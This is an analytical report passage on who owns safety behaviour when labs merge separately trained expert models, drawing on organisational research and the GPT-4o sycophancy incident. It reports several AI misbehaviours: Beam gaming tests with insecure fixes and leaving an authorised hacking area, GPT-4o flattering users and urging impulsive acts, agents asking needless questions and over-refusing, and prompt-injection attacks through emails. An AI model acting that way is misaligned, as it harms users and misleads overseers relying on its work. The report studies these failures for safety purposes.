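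The effect of merging on safety can vary just as much between languages. In Aakanksha and colleagues' SFT experiment, linear merging kept about a third of the effect of safety training across six languages. In English it kept none of the effect. Harmful answers fell by 58.2% with the merged model and by 58.5% with the model trained without safety data. In Hindi the merged model was safer than the safety-only model.

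Cohere reports that merging Command A's experts lowered performance by an average of 1.8%. If all six domains counted equally, safety could have fallen by 10.8% while the other five stayed the same. Safety could also have improved while other abilities lost more. The figure describes the model before polishing, so it can't show how much of the safety expert's behaviour reached users.

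## Who is responsible for safety behaviour that crosses domains?

A harmful request can be written in Arabic, given to an agent that can send emails, or framed as a programming task. The safety team could train the model's response, but so could the team that works on languages, agents or code. Somebody has to write the policy for such requests, supply the training data and test the model's responses. Developers divide these three jobs differently, and in some cases nobody appears to do one of them.

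### Languages

Cohere tested Command A's safety in nine of the 23 languages it supports. It automatically translated its English prompts on misinformation and on violence and hate, then had multilingual annotators correct the translations and make them sound natural. Every language got the same prompts, so the scores are comparable. Cohere used a language model to judge the answers, either in the original language or in English translation, depending on which had worked better for that language on a development set.

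The annotators had a larger part in the over-refusal test, where they tried to provoke unnecessary refusals. Cohere added natural prompts to those it had translated from English. In Japanese, Chinese, German, Korean and Arabic, no model in the comparison was both safer than Command A and less prone to over-refusal. Cohere calls Command A competitive in the other four languages.

The safety scores cover only two of the policy's five areas and leave out self-harm and sexual content, where Command A had its lowest scores in English. Translated prompts can test whether the model recognises a familiar request in Korean, but not whether it recognises one that only a Korean speaker would think to make. More than half of the supported languages have no published safety result.

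The multilingual expert was trained on the data for these languages. Cohere lists multilingual safety as one task in that data, alongside translation, reasoning, retrieval and agents, but doesn't say how much its multilingual and safety annotators overlapped. An integrator who lowers the multilingual expert's merge weight also removes some non-English safety training, and a safety team that watches only its own expert's weight would not notice.

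Upstage trained twelve experts for Solar Open 2, a model built for Korean use, but none was a language expert. The safety expert therefore had to learn what counts as harmful among Korean users and under Korean law, unless that knowledge came from earlier training. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, a model can be fluent in Korean and still apply foreign standards of which requests are harmful.

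Upstage supports this with a blind comparison of Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Judges preferred Solar Open 2 on 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 26.6%. A win was decisive if the losing answer contained a factual error or was garbled. Solar Open 2 won decisively on 21.2% of turns and lost decisively on 8.5%. Its lead was widest on alignment, honesty and safety.

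That is weak evidence for the claim about norms. A preference doesn't show how often either model helped with something harmful or refused something harmless, and Upstage doesn't say who the judges were. In the conversational safety test that Reflection ran on 13 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests, at about 46%, so Solar Open 2 might have beaten it on safety in any language.

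Reflection removed conversations containing non-English text from part of the training data for Beam's alignment expert, because it intended the model mainly for use in English. Beam's refusals in other languages probably depend heavily on behaviour that carries over from English.

### Agents

AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of malicious tasks for tool-using models, was an early attempt to measure whether safety training holds when a model can act. Several 2026 studies compared chat and tool use directly and found that refusals often fail to carry over. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models that refused a prompt in a text-only setting committed violations on the same prompt once they had tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its behaviour with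 tools. In some cases, the two differed on up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat.

Part of the cause may be the text that surrounds the request. An agent's input includes a description of its role, instructions for using tools and a specification of each tool. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) took 400 harmful tool-use requests, paired each with a minimally reworded harmless version, and presented them in both chat and agent formats. The agent format made the models substantially less safe and weakened the internal patterns that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In most companies, the people who write tool specifications probably work on agents or products, so they can affect refusals without changing any safety data.

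Strengthening chat refusals may not make tool calls safer. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker during tool selection in four of the five models. Restoring the signal changed only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by removing the call rather than making it safe. An integrator who gives a chat-trained safety expert more weight could run into the same limit.

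*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar failure when models control robots, although it used small samples and one wording per task. These studies all tested complete models and did not examine merging, so the gap can appear before an integrator combines anything. A safety expert trained only on conversations has the gap from the start.

Reflection trained its alignment expert on both conversations and agent tasks. During RL, the judge of an agent task received the earlier turns and the unsafe action in question. Reflection then tested Beam separately in each setting.

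The conversational test has 100 human-written conversations in each of 15 harm categories, about half of them adversarial. Beam's 88.9% rate on harmful requests in this test combines clear and ambiguous cases. Beam refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests but 83.4% of harmful ones with an ambiguous or innocent-looking framing. It answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests and 70.8% of permissible ones in grey areas.

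The agent test has two parts. In the static part, Reflection places the model partway through a task, where the next tool call would be unsafe. Beam never complied. In the dynamic part, another language model plays a malicious user who opens with a legitimate task and then pursues a harmful goal for up to 15 turns. Beam complied in 14.5% of these runs. A single step towards the harmful goal can count as a failure, even if the model refuses later.

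Eight of the 13 models had a perfect static score, yet their dynamic failure rates ranged from 4.4% to 37.0%. A lab that ran only the static test could not have told them apart. Chat results were no better a guide to dynamic failure rates. The table compares six of the models on the 11 harm categories that both tests cover, using averages of Reflection's published figures.

| Model | Harmful chat requests refused or redirected | Harmful compliance in dynamic agent test |
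|---|---|---|
| Beam | 89.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.2% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.7% | 52.7% |

Beam had the highest refusal rate in chat but came sixth in the agent test. Across the 12 models with complete figures, the two rankings are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). Twelve models are too few to be conclusive, and the chat test counts even a vague answer to a harmful request as a failure. Still, a safety team would have learned almost nothing from these chat scores about which model was safest as an agent.

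Reflection left biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber harms out of the agent test because, it says, realistic simulations are hard to build and its other evaluations cover these areas. Those evaluations mostly measure what Beam can do, though some also record refusals. The agent test results also don't include how often Beam refuses harmless agent tasks, so they can't show whether a safer agent is just overcautious.

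One of Reflection's safeguards is outside the model. Attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. In two tests of this attack, Beam carried out the attacker's goal 3.1% and 3.6% of the time. Reflection then added a short policy to Mirror, the software that runs Beam as an agent, telling the model to ignore such instructions. The rates fell to 0.3% and zero. Whoever maintains Mirror therefore shares responsibility for safety, and people who run Beam in other software need to add a similar policy themselves.

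### Code

A program that tries thousands of passwords can test a company's own login page or break into a stranger's account. Requests for such programs are called dual-use, and the code may be identical in both cases. The cases differ in who is asking, whether they have permission and what they plan to do.

Automatic tests check only whether a program works. When Cohere trained its code expert with RL, the reward was the share of tests passed, and an answer without a valid code block earned −1.0. A refusal in plain words would therefore score worse than a program that failed every test. Cohere doesn't say whether the code data contained requests the model should refuse. If it did, the reward would have discouraged refusal unless somebody made an exception; otherwise, the code expert got no practice in refusing.

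Adding a judge to the code team's training would help only partly. Reflection's RL system can use a judge model to veto answers that have passed the automatic tests. A safety team could ask for a veto on harmful code, although Reflection doesn't say that any team did. Under a pass-or-fail reward, vetoed code would score zero, the same as a refusal, so the reward wouldn't favour refusing. Someone would also have to label the harmful prompts and reward refusals on them.

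It is also unclear who is responsible for the policy. Cohere's five core areas don't include cyberattacks, so its code team had no published rule to apply. Reflection has a category for offensive cyber work, and Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in that category in conversation. Reflection hired the security company Gray Swan to run tests under heavier pressure, using 100 text-only cyber scenarios, 46 of them dual-use. Individual attacks rarely worked, but an automated attacker allowed up to 200 attempts could succeed in most scenarios.

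Some unsafe coding involves no harmful request. In another Gray Swan test, Beam could finish a job properly or take a forbidden shortcut. It adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests in 6 of 44 runs. When it could complete a hacking exercise only by leaving the authorised area, it left in 4 of 5 runs, but it never left when a permitted solution existed. These samples are small. A safety expert trained on refusals might do little about either behaviour, because the user asked for something legitimate. The team that designs the coding rewards is better placed to prevent both. In Beam's distillation, code and terminal prompts went only to the agentic expert, so that team's work mattered more than the alignment team's.

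### Three ways to assign ownership

Developers can give safety cases that cross domains to one safety expert, spread safety data across all the experts, or train on everything together after the merge.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| One safety expert for every domain | The safety team has to build tasks in other teams' fields | Solar Open 2, and Beam within a broader alignment expert |
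| Safety data inside every expert | Every team needs labels, judges and the same reading of the policy | Command A in part, through its multilingual expert |
| Joint training after the merge | All domains compete in one run again, late in the project | Command A's polishing |

With a single safety expert, one team can apply the same policy and the same balance between refusing and helping everywhere. But that team also has to cover a very wide range of cases. Reflection's conversational test contains 1,500 conversations. Matching that number in each of nine languages would take 13,500, and adding equally large agent and coding tests in each language would bring the total to 40,500 cases. No developer is likely to write that many by hand, which helps explain why Cohere translated prompts from only two areas.

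Training an expert on another team's tasks can also have side effects. Reflection trained its alignment expert, rather than its agentic expert, on RL tasks for general tool use. Some of these tasks rewarded the model for asking a simulated user for missing details. The model then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add two penalties to the helpfulness reward. In distillation, a single safety expert also depends on the routing rule to detect harmful requests within coding or agent tasks.

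Training every expert on safety data reduces the dependence on routing, because a code expert that has learned to refuse can correct the student even when it receives a prompt meant for another expert. It also helps in weight merging, because under equal weights a change that all six experts learn reaches the merged model in full, while a change that only one learns shrinks to a sixth.

However, the six teams would have to teach nearly the same behaviour. Inconsistent formatting alone could make Cohere's experts degrade one another when merged, and differences over what counts as harmful could be more serious. Safety data is also harder to produce in bulk than code data, because people have to label more of it. No published pipeline clearly uses this arrangement in full. Cohere doesn't say whether the cross-domain data it gave every expert included safety examples.

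Joint training after the merge works on something close to the model that users will receive, so a developer can present a harmful request in Arabic that involves both code and tools, and reward the response directly. Cohere says polishing is important for safety, which supports this arrangement. However, joint training brings back the problem that separate experts were supposed to solve, because one run needs the agent team's simulated environments, the code team's tests and judges for every language, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each. Upstage and Reflection had no such stage and ended post-training with distillation.

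No published study compares the three arrangements on the same model. The evidence on agents favours training refusals on actual tool calls, which a developer can do under any of the three if some team builds the tasks. Command A combined a safety expert, safety data in the multilingual expert and joint polishing. Cohere doesn't say who would have decided if the safety and multilingual teams had disagreed about a request in Arabic. If nobody had decided, averaging the two experts would have produced some mixture of their answers.

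## What does organisational research predict about work divided this way?

Software engineers and management scholars have studied how teams divide up work on programs, cars and jet engines. Applying their findings to an expert-then-merge pipeline takes some inference, but it still yields specific predictions about which dependencies teams will overlook and who will be responsible for the result.

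### Fixed interfaces

Companies split work into modules so that teams can make progress without constantly consulting one another. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treated a module as "a responsibility assignment", meaning a set of decisions that belongs to one group, not just a section of code.

Parnas's example was a program that takes every line of a text, rotates it by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. The conventional design gave each processing step its own module. Every module depended on how the computer stored the lines, so changing the storage format meant changing them all. In Parnas's alternative, only one module depended on the format, and the others got the characters they needed through it. The same change affected only that module. This principle is called information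 hiding. Teams still had to agree on interfaces before they could work independently, but the interfaces were simple enough to settle early.

Parnas compared the two designs by listing likely changes and checking how much of each design they would affect. The table does the same for weight merging, based on the pipeline's design.

| Change | Who has to act | Whose results can change |
|---|---|---|
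| The safety team tries another preference formula | Safety team | Everyone's, after the next merge |
| The code team trains its expert for longer | Code team | Everyone's, after the next merge |
| The lab adds cyberattacks to its refusal policy | Safety, code and agent teams | Everyone's, after the next merge |
| The lab changes the starting model | Every team | Everyone's |

The pipeline looks fairly modular in the second column but not in the third, because each parameter of the merged model is an average over all the experts.

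In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argued that before a company can divide a product safely, its designers must find out which parts depend on which, and why. The designers must then remove some of those dependencies by setting rules for the architecture, the interfaces and the tests (summarised in Colfer and Baldwin, *The mirroring hypothesis*, 2016). IBM's System/360, the first modular computer system, allowed specialist companies to enter the industry and make individual modules.

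Cohere set some rules of this kind for Command A, such as starting all the experts from the same model. But it also had to revise the experts' training to make them merge well, which suggests it discovered some of the dependencies only after dividing the work. Cohere doesn't mention a comparable rule for safety, such as one requiring every expert, including the one for code, to keep refusing a shared set of harmful prompts.

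### Do products copy their makers?

In 1967 the computer scientist Melvin Conway submitted an article to the *Harvard Business Review* arguing that any organisation that designs a system will copy its own communication structure in the design. Conway recalls that the journal rejected it because he had not proved his thesis. A computing magazine published it the following year, and the idea became known as Conway's law. *How do committees invent* (2022), an online summary of the article, adds a point that matters for safety: however a company organises its designers, some designs are out of reach because the people who would need to talk to each other have no channel.

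The law predicts that a lab's list of experts will resemble its list of teams, with gaps where teams rarely talk. If the safety and agent teams rarely talk, for example, nobody is likely to build training tasks in which an agent should refuse a tool call. Upstage's twelve experts and Kuaishou's five may reflect how the companies organise their staff, or may be sensible technical divisions. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing who worked in which team and when each company chose its experts.

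MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested a version of Conway's idea by comparing pairs of programs that did the same job. In each pair, loosely organised open-source volunteers had written one program, and a small, tightly organised team, usually inside a company, had written the other. If a product's structure reflects the structure of the organisation that made it, the volunteers' programs should be more modular.

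The researchers measured modularity by recording which source files call functions in which others and then following the chains of calls. If file A uses file C and C uses E, a change to E can affect A. The propagation cost is the share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, on average. In their six-file example, 15 of the 36 possible pairs are connected, counting each file's connection to itself, so the propagation cost is 42%.

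| Type of program | Loosely organised makers | Tightly organised makers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system, Linux and Solaris | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system, Linux and XNU | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

In all five types of program, the volunteers' version was more modular, by a factor of up to six. That would happen by chance about once in 32 tries. But the researchers included only large, successful open-source projects. Volunteers may avoid a tangled program because it is hard to contribute to. If so, modularity helps a loose organisation survive, and the organisation doesn't necessarily produce the modularity.

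Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of what they call mirroring, a match between the ties among people and the technical dependencies in their work. Of the 50 studies that looked for this pattern in companies and industries, 35 found it clearly, 11 partly and 4 not at all. Among 18 studies of open collaborative projects, most of them in software, 10 did not find it. Mirroring is therefore common but far from universal. A correlation also doesn't show whether the organisation shaped the product or the reverse.

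### Separate teams, blended parameters

An expert-then-merge pipeline is an odd case for this research because modular teams build a product that isn't modular. If six experts each serve one domain, MacCormack and colleagues' measure would count how many of the 36 expert-domain pairs allow a change in the expert to affect the domain. After weight merging, all 36 do, which is a propagation cost of 100%. Distillation doesn't remove the dependencies either, since Tian and colleagues' student model lost medical ability when they added a mathematics teacher that supervised none of the medical prompts.

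The measure counts possible effects but not their size. Command A's domains responded only slightly to large changes in the merge weights, so many of the 36 connections may hardly matter in practice, though a rare connection can matter a great deal for safety.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares AI components to the ingredients of a soup, which blend together, unlike Lego bricks, which stay unchanged when connected, so a builder can later see which one is at fault. In the paper's formal sense, a system isn't modular if different sets of upstream operations could have produced the same final behaviour. Weight merging is a simple case. If the safety team's training raises a parameter by 2 and the code team's leaves it alone, an equal average of the two experts raises it by 1. The result is the same if the code team's training raises it by 2 and the safety team's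 leaves it alone, so nobody can tell from the average which team was responsible.

One objection, suggested by Parnas's own work, is that merging the experts doesn't matter if engineers can go back to the separate versions. Parnas pointed out that two programs divided differently could be identical once a computer had assembled them, and that the boundaries between modules might not be visible in the running code. Engineers should therefore keep the divided version for making changes, along with a program that maps it onto the running version. A lab can do something similar by storing its experts and its merge recipe.

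The objection is right about storage but not about behaviour. In ordinary software, an interface limits what one module can do to another, and those limits still hold after assembly if the engineers have respected them. A merge recipe records exactly how the parameters were combined but doesn't limit how the merged model will behave. A safety team can repair its expert on its own and still not know whether the repair will reach users until the integrator has merged the experts again.

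Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, so checking the parts one at a time can't establish it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the software shut down the engines too early because it mistook a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs for a landing. The signal was normal for the legs, and the software followed its specification, so neither part had failed.

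A merged model can fail in the same way. The safety expert may refuse everything it should, and the code expert may write excellent programs, yet the merged model may help someone steal passwords. Leveson's argument also extends beyond the model. Testing Beam alone, for example, would have missed the protection that Reflection added in the software that runs it.

Colfer and Baldwin also reviewed studies of how well companies performed when their organisation did or didn't match the product. In partial mirroring, a company divides the tasks but keeps people who understand more than their own task.

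| Match between organisation and product | Cases that performed well | Cases that performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
| Partially mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Unmirrored | 13 | 10 |

(The cases add up to slightly more than the 64 studies, apparently because a few studies count twice.)

Separate teams with a blended product would go in the last row, where the record is mixed. The ten failures had a common cause, which Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization. Companies split the work as if the product were modular, unaware of hidden dependencies, and dealt with the surprises as they arose. Ford, for example, moved quickly in the 1990s to have suppliers design and test whole sections of its cars, and failed. Hyundai went more slowly and seemed to be succeeding. Most of the successes in that row came from close, long-term cooperation between companies.

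The research predicts trouble when teams assume their work is as separate as the division between them suggests, not that merging experts will fail. *MergeBench* and similar experiments help labs avoid this by revealing dependencies before a release. According to *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* (2017), the problem is worse in new kinds of work, because engineers misjudge where the module boundaries are and watch the wrong dependencies. A merging group might, for instance, check the experts' formatting carefully and never notice that the wording of tool specifications affects refusals.

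### Specialists need integrators

In the 1960s Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared differentiation and integration in companies in the plastics, food and container industries. Differentiation is how far departments differ in their goals, time horizons and ways of working, and integration is how well they work together. Differentiation makes integration harder, but the best performers in a fast-changing industry had plenty of both. Lawrence and Lorsch also found that effective integrators, the people who coordinate departments, owed their influence to knowledge. *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, a short online summary, adds that the way a company measures and rewards its departments can push them apart or together.

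This research predicts that a lab with more specialised experts will need a stronger integrator. Reflection had two teachers to reconcile for Beam, while Upstage had twelve for Solar Open 2 and deliberately let each be unbalanced. Somebody at Upstage therefore had much more to correct. The point about rewards also applies, because a code team judged only by the code expert's scores has little reason to spend time on an adjustment that would preserve refusals after the merge.

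Colfer and Baldwin similarly describe partially mirrored industries, such as aircraft engines, in which the companies that assembled complex products had to understand parts they didn't make. All 20 partially mirrored cases did well, but researchers often choose successful companies to study, so some failures may have gone unreported.

An integrator with this broader knowledge would understand the refusal policy well enough to notice when a merged model has lost the policy's finer distinctions, which someone who knows only the scores would probably miss. Labs publish almost nothing about what their integrators know, so it is unclear which description fits them better.

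### Many hands

Suppose a released model writes a working program that steals saved passwords. The policy's author left cyberattacks off the list, the code team rewarded programs that ran, and the integrator sent every coding prompt to the code expert. The manager who approved the release saw good refusal scores from ordinary conversations. Each may have done a reasonable job, so it is hard to say who is responsible for the program.

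Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation collectively, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's action helped cause the outcome and whether that person could have acted otherwise.

Both questions are difficult in a merge. The obvious test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a given person's contribution. For example, a merged model might refuse a request when its total score is zero or higher, with the safety expert contributing +3, the code expert −4 and the agent expert −4. The total is −5, so the model complies. Removing either the code expert or the agent expert raises the total to −1, so the model still complies. The code and agent teams can each truthfully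 say that their expert made no difference, although the model would have refused if both experts had been removed.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this excuse because accepting it for one person would mean accepting it for everyone. He counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have required it in the absence of any other sufficient cause. By that standard, both teams helped cause the failure.

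Thompson allows ignorance as an excuse only when it isn't deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Enough experiments have now found weaker refusals after merging that a manager at a large lab could hardly claim to be surprised by them. A junior engineer who changed an averaging rule and had no access to the safety tests would have a better excuse.

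In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and described three further barriers to accountability. Developers can treat bugs as unavoidable, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies can own software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit all four barriers for machine learning. Merging offers new ways to treat faults as unavoidable and to blame the computer. If a merged model refuses fewer harmful requests, an engineer could call this a normal see-saw effect, or say that an automated search chose the merge weights, even though people decided what the search should maximise and how much safety counted.

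David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects about how they saw their responsibilities. Many thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were for somebody earlier or later in the AI supply chain to answer.

Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this attitude is, and the engineers were talking about systems built from other people's software, not about experts merged inside one lab. Still, the finding suggests that having a safety expert at all carries a risk, because a code team that knows another team is training the model to refuse may feel free to stop thinking about refusals. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) points out that responsibility fragments when many organisations build an AI system together. But *No One to Blame* (2026) also lists diluted responsibility within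 a single organisation as one of nine categories of unaccountability in AI, so keeping all the work in-house doesn't avoid the problem.

### Tracing a harmful answer

Thompson's questions are easier to answer if the lab can find where a failure began. A lab that has saved a copy of the model from each stage can give every copy the harmful request many times, since answers vary, and see at which stage the model stops refusing.

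| What the tests show | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The safety expert complies | The policy, the safety data or the expert's training |
| The safety expert refuses but the combined model complies | The merge weights, the routing or another expert |
| The combined model refuses but the polished one complies | Polishing |
| The released model refuses alone but complies inside a product | Standing instructions, tools or other software |

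This usually identifies a stage, but finding the cause within it is harder. For example, Beam's drop in refusals points to distillation but not to a particular cause.

In weight merging, the integrator can drop one expert at a time, but as the password example shows, this can miss two experts that cause a failure together. Testing every combination of six experts takes 64 merges, which is feasible for a single request. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers have 4,096 combinations, and each would need its own distillation run. Command A's second-round experts all started from the first merged model. To learn what one first-round expert contributed to the finished model, Cohere would therefore have to redo the first merge without it, train six new experts and repeat the polishing.

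Hopkins and colleagues call links between components "hidden interactions" when the person at the end of the chain doesn't know about them. Command A's multilingual project used the best answers from all the expert models as training data, so one expert's behaviour could reach the merged model through another expert. An integrator who treated the six experts as independent would misjudge where a behaviour came from.

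Outsiders can do very little of this. Even when a lab releases a model's parameters, people who download them get only the final stage. The lab is in a much better position. Hopkins and colleagues note that when one organisation controls all the components, its teams can fix problems internally, without the barriers that exist between separate companies.

A lab can also repair a failure without finding its cause. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. An integrator can correct a model by giving the safety expert more weight, whatever caused the failure, but preventing the same failure in the next model requires knowing more about the cause.

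### The case for a named safety expert

Separate experts look bad for accountability so far, but the alternative, a single training run on a mixture of data, blends the parts even more thoroughly. Nobody can take the safety part out of that model and test it, because it never existed separately.

When one team trains a separate safety expert and signs off on it, the team has test results from the day of the handover. If the released model refuses less often, the team can show how much was lost after its work ended. The estimated fall from about 93% to 88.9% for Beam is visible only because there was an alignment expert to compare it with. In a mixed run, the safety team would see only the 88.9% and couldn't prove that anything better had been possible.

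Separate training also protects the resources given to safety. In a shared data mixture, another team can ask for a slightly larger share each week, and safety's share can shrink without anyone formally deciding to cut it. A safety expert can have its own budget and, as at Cohere, its own learning rates. A lab can also record each merge weight or routing rule with the name of whoever approved it. If the refusal policy changes, it is clear which team should update the model.

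Parnas treated software modules as assignments of responsibility. Thompson proposes appointing overseers to address the problem of many hands. He concedes that this means "creating more hands", but with "more precisely defined responsibilities". *What's my role* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical method that safety engineers can use to define them. They write each duty in the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", then check for duties that nobody has, that two people have, or that nobody has communicated. At a lab that trains separate experts, this check could quickly reveal that nobody is responsible for labelling harmful coding prompts.

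The weakness in this case is that the safety team owns the expert, while the harm comes from the combined model. Ryan and colleagues describe how the human operator of an AI system can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for outputs that resulted from other people's decisions. A safety team could end up in the same position if it is responsible for the safety expert but has no say over the merge weights. Clear ownership would then make it easier to blame the safety team for other people's merging decisions.

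*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility between companies according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Applied inside a lab, these criteria would divide responsibility differently than the experts' labels do. The safety team usually knows the most about refusals but may lose control when it hands over its expert. The integrator then has control but perhaps less knowledge, and a manager may be the only person who can delay the release.

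Separation therefore makes it clearer who is responsible for each input. It clarifies responsibility for the result only if someone is responsible for the safety of the combined model, has the authority to send it back, and can see the tests from every stage. Thompson would want that person to be independent and knowledgeable, but he admits that these aims are in tension, since people learn the most about an organisation by working closely with its members. A safety lead who sits with the merging group will understand the model better than an outside reviewer, but will also feel more pressure to meet the release deadline.

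### What would settle it

Most of these predictions concern things that labs could easily observe but outsiders can't. The table lists evidence that would help decide between them.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts copy the organisation chart | The list of experts changes after a reorganisation | The list changes after tests show which domains conflict |
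| Hidden dependencies cause failures | Safety failures cluster where two teams' domains meet | A mixed run with the same data fails in the same places |
| More specialists need stronger integrators | Labs whose integrators know the refusal policy lose less safety in the merge | Losses depend only on the merging method |
| A safety expert makes other teams less careful | Code and agent teams drop their own safety tests once it exists | Those teams keep or add tests |
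| Separation dilutes accountability | Reviews of incidents end without a stage or an owner | Reviews find both, and the owner had the power to act |
| Separation strengthens accountability | Safety teams use the expert's scores to get a merge reopened | Safety teams report the loss and the release goes ahead unchanged |

The last two predictions can both come true at the same company. Its staff might trace a failure to a routing rule within a day, then find that the rule's author had never heard of the refusal policy and that the safety team had never seen the rule.

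## Where do safety staff sit, and who can stop a release?

AI companies publish more about who approves a finished model than about who trains and merges it. OpenAI has described its approval process in detail but hasn't said whether it merges separately trained experts. Reflection merges experts and has published how it tested Beam, but it hasn't published who approved the release. Most of the evidence about who approves releases therefore comes from a company that may not merge experts.

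### Safety staff at Reflection and OpenAI

Reflection lists the people who built Beam alphabetically and without roles, as Cohere did for Command A, but it does explain who managed the training runs. Each run had a designated owner, and a "rev captain" for each area of work tracked proposed changes, coordinated the criteria for accepting them, ran the final checks and started the job. The checks that Reflection describes compare the model's error, speed and memory use with expected values, and don't include refusals. In principle, a captain could leave a safety fix out of a run because it missed the deadline, without making any judgement about safety.

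Reflection AI has advertised two safety jobs, one near each end of its pipeline. The *Member of Technical Staff* would develop the SFT and RL in Beam's safety training and be "responsible for the safety of the model". The *Member of Technical Staff Safety Lead* would run adversarial tests, work with the alignment team and check every release against the company's risk thresholds, as a "critical gatekeeper". Distillation happens between the stages these jobs cover, and Reflection doesn't say who chose the routing percentages used in it.

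People who work on safety both before and after the merge have the advantage of knowing how the safety expert originally behaved, but they are also judging their own team's work. A job advert only describes a role a company wants to fill, so it doesn't show whether the gatekeeper can stop a release alone or must persuade an executive to do it.

In 2025 OpenAI moved its model behaviour team into post-training. The move brought the team closer to the training choices that determine how a model behaves, but it may also have put the team under managers who are responsible for the model's other abilities.

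Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects.

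Constantin concludes that no single team has the whole picture any more, though by OpenAI's account Jain should have it. How well this works depends on what her staff tell her, because two leaders could each miss a risk that involves both hacking and self-improvement, much as two expert models can both fail to catch a harmful coding request.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a launch decision that went wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

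For updates like this one, OpenAI often tests many small changes to training independently, then combines them in a single model. As in expert merging, changes that work well separately can interact badly. But the changes OpenAI describes are adjustments to a training process, not separately trained experts.

This update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

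An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new rewards each give the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If engineers add one new reward with 15% of the total weight, the frank answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.645. If they add both, with 15% each, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. A team that tested each new reward separately would see the frank answer win both times and miss the problem.

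OpenAI did test the combined model before launching it.

| Check | What OpenAI learned | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good | Supported the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | OpenAI's stated reason for launching |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | OpenAI launched despite their doubts |
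| Safety tests with the power to block a launch | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users | Did not address sycophancy |

The testers' warning about GPT-4o was vague. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the company's launch tests. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches.

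So OpenAI had to choose whether to trust the favourable numbers or a few people's impressions. It launched the new version, and later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear. That night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

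OpenAI's account uses "we" for everyone involved, so it is unclear who made the decision, or whether the testers who had doubts wanted to delay the launch or just record a concern. The testers might also describe the disagreement differently.

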